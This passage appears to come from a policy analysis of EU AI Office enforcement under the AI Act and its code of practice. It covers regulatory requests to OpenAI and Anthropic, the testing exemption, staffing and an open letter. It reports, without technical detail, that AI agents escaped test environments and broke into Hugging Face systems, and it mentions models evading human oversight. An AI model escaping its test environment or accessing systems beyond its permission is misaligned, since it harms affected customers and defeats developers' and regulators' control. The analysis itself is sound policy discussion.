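OpenAI and Anthropic had signed all three chapters and still received requests. Meta had signed none, and Borak lists it among the companies whose models were involved in hacking incidents, but no public report names it as having received questions about them. This appears to be the reverse of what the guidelines promised, but Meta did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it, so it may have received an unreported request. Its incident may also have had less effect in the EU.

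No public report describes a provider ending an inquiry by showing that it adhered to the code. The AI Office rejected documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. If these included the model reports that the code calls for, then following the code's reporting rules did not satisfy the regulator, but if the companies sent only technical accounts of the break-ins, the rejection is weak evidence about the code.

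Outsiders learn about a request only when an official mentions it or a journalist finds out, which is most likely after a well-known incident. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how the Office treats most providers. The Office has also had these powers for only four months. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the Digital Services Act's main rules taking effect for large platforms, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The lack of fines under the AI Act so far would be unsurprising whether or not the Office gives the code much weight.

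### Whether the Act covers models that escape from tests

The Commission may not have had the power to investigate the break-ins, because Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny. He thought it a stretch to argue that an agent's escape meant the company had put it into service. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* also concludes that the exemption probably puts the Hugging Face break-in outside the Act's reporting rules.

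A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why somebody should regulate these tests, but Article 2(8) has no exception for a test that goes wrong. It does have an exception for testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. A model that breaks out of a simulated environment does not easily fit that definition.

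The Commission has two stronger arguments. The first depends on which models were involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Digital SME Alliance, a trade association, points out that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, has been released and is available in Europe. If OpenAI released it before the test, the exemption for testing before a model goes on the market would not apply to it. The exemption may still apply to the other model.

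The second argument is that some duties begin before release. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that a provider must also tell the Commission when it learns it is building a model with systemic risk. These rules would make little sense if the Act covered nothing a company did before release. A company could still reply that a duty to assess the risks of development does not make it liable for an accident during a test.

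The code somewhat strengthens the Commission's position against signatories, who accept in the Safety and Security chapter that they should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. The code cannot extend the Act, but as signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to argue that their tests fall outside the Commission's remit.

Another difficulty is that the incidents happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Virkkunen nonetheless considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). If the Commission fined either company over the July incidents, the EU courts would probably have to settle both questions.

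### A report that interprets Commitment 8 like a statute

On 28 October the EU's Publications Office issued the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Its listed author is the Commission department that includes the AI Office. The report covers Commitment 8 of the Safety and Security chapter, on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 calls for a provider to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the system works. Two further measures cover resources and a healthy risk culture.

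The report interprets the commitment the way lawyers interpret EU legislation, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, and then the commitment's purpose. It also applies two general principles of EU law: proportionality, which limits burdens to what is necessary, and *effet utile*, under which a rule should have practical effect. It adds best practice from other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities for providers and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

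Suppose a provider makes one manager responsible both for reducing a risk and for giving assurance that the reduction worked. The wording of the measure might not clearly forbid this, but its purpose suggests that somebody else should do the checking, since people are poor judges of their own work. Proportionality might allow a small company more freedom than a large one.

By using these methods, the Commission's department treats the code as having a correct meaning that signatories cannot decide for themselves. This fits the argument from *James Elliott* that the Court of Justice could interpret the code as it interprets harmonised standards. The abstract also describes providers as "required" to define responsibilities, which is strong language for a voluntary document.

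The report does not change the code's legal status. Lawyers also consider wording, context and purpose when they read contracts, and the legislature wrote in July that codes have limited legal effect. The report may have a greater practical effect, because AI Office staff now have a checklist against which to compare a signatory's framework or another provider's gap analysis. A provider that departs from the checklist has not necessarily departed from the code, let alone broken the Act, but it may have to explain itself in more detail than the code specifies.

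### Staff and strategy

The AI Office has few people to check the answers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 staff in late July. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), a Commission official said that 38 of the AI Office's 145 staff work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The safety team has roughly one person for each company that received a request in August.

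The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which according to Soares depend on the EU's 2027 budget. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) instead reported them as an expansion already under way. Christoph cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the European Commission had hired external specialists, including the non-profit evaluator METR, to help regulators spot signs of models evading human oversight. The Office can also consult the 60 independent experts on the Scientific Panel. Most of them work in academia, according to the Commission, so they cannot replace full-time investigators.

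The Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not enough. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would invite the main developers to discuss how to support the industry's own efforts to "pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026).

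There is a good case for this approach while the Office is small. The Office depends on developers to volunteer information, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in July, and they might be more guarded if every disclosure led to an investigation. Christoph adds that dialogue can produce binding commitments without years of litigation. Politics may also encourage caution. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

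Critics worry that developers will get used to gentle treatment. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had co-signed a letter urging the Commission to use its powers, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement were "likely to set the tone for years". Many British companies kept giving poor explanations under the corporate governance code when investors did not object, which supports the concern. Touzet accepts that resources are limited and wants the Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

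In November three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell made a similar demand in an open letter, which Uuk summarises. They want the Commission to enforce both the Act and the code fully, and to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The Commission can fine a company only under the Act, so to enforce the code fully it would have to treat the code's measures as what Article 55 requires unless a provider shows that its alternative is adequate.

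The letter also asks the EU to verify companies' claims, including those about computing power and evaluation results, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. To verify an evaluation result, the Office would need access to the model so that it or an independent expert could repeat the test. It can demand that access under Article 92 if a provider's answers to a formal request are insufficient, so the next step may depend on how OpenAI and Anthropic reply.
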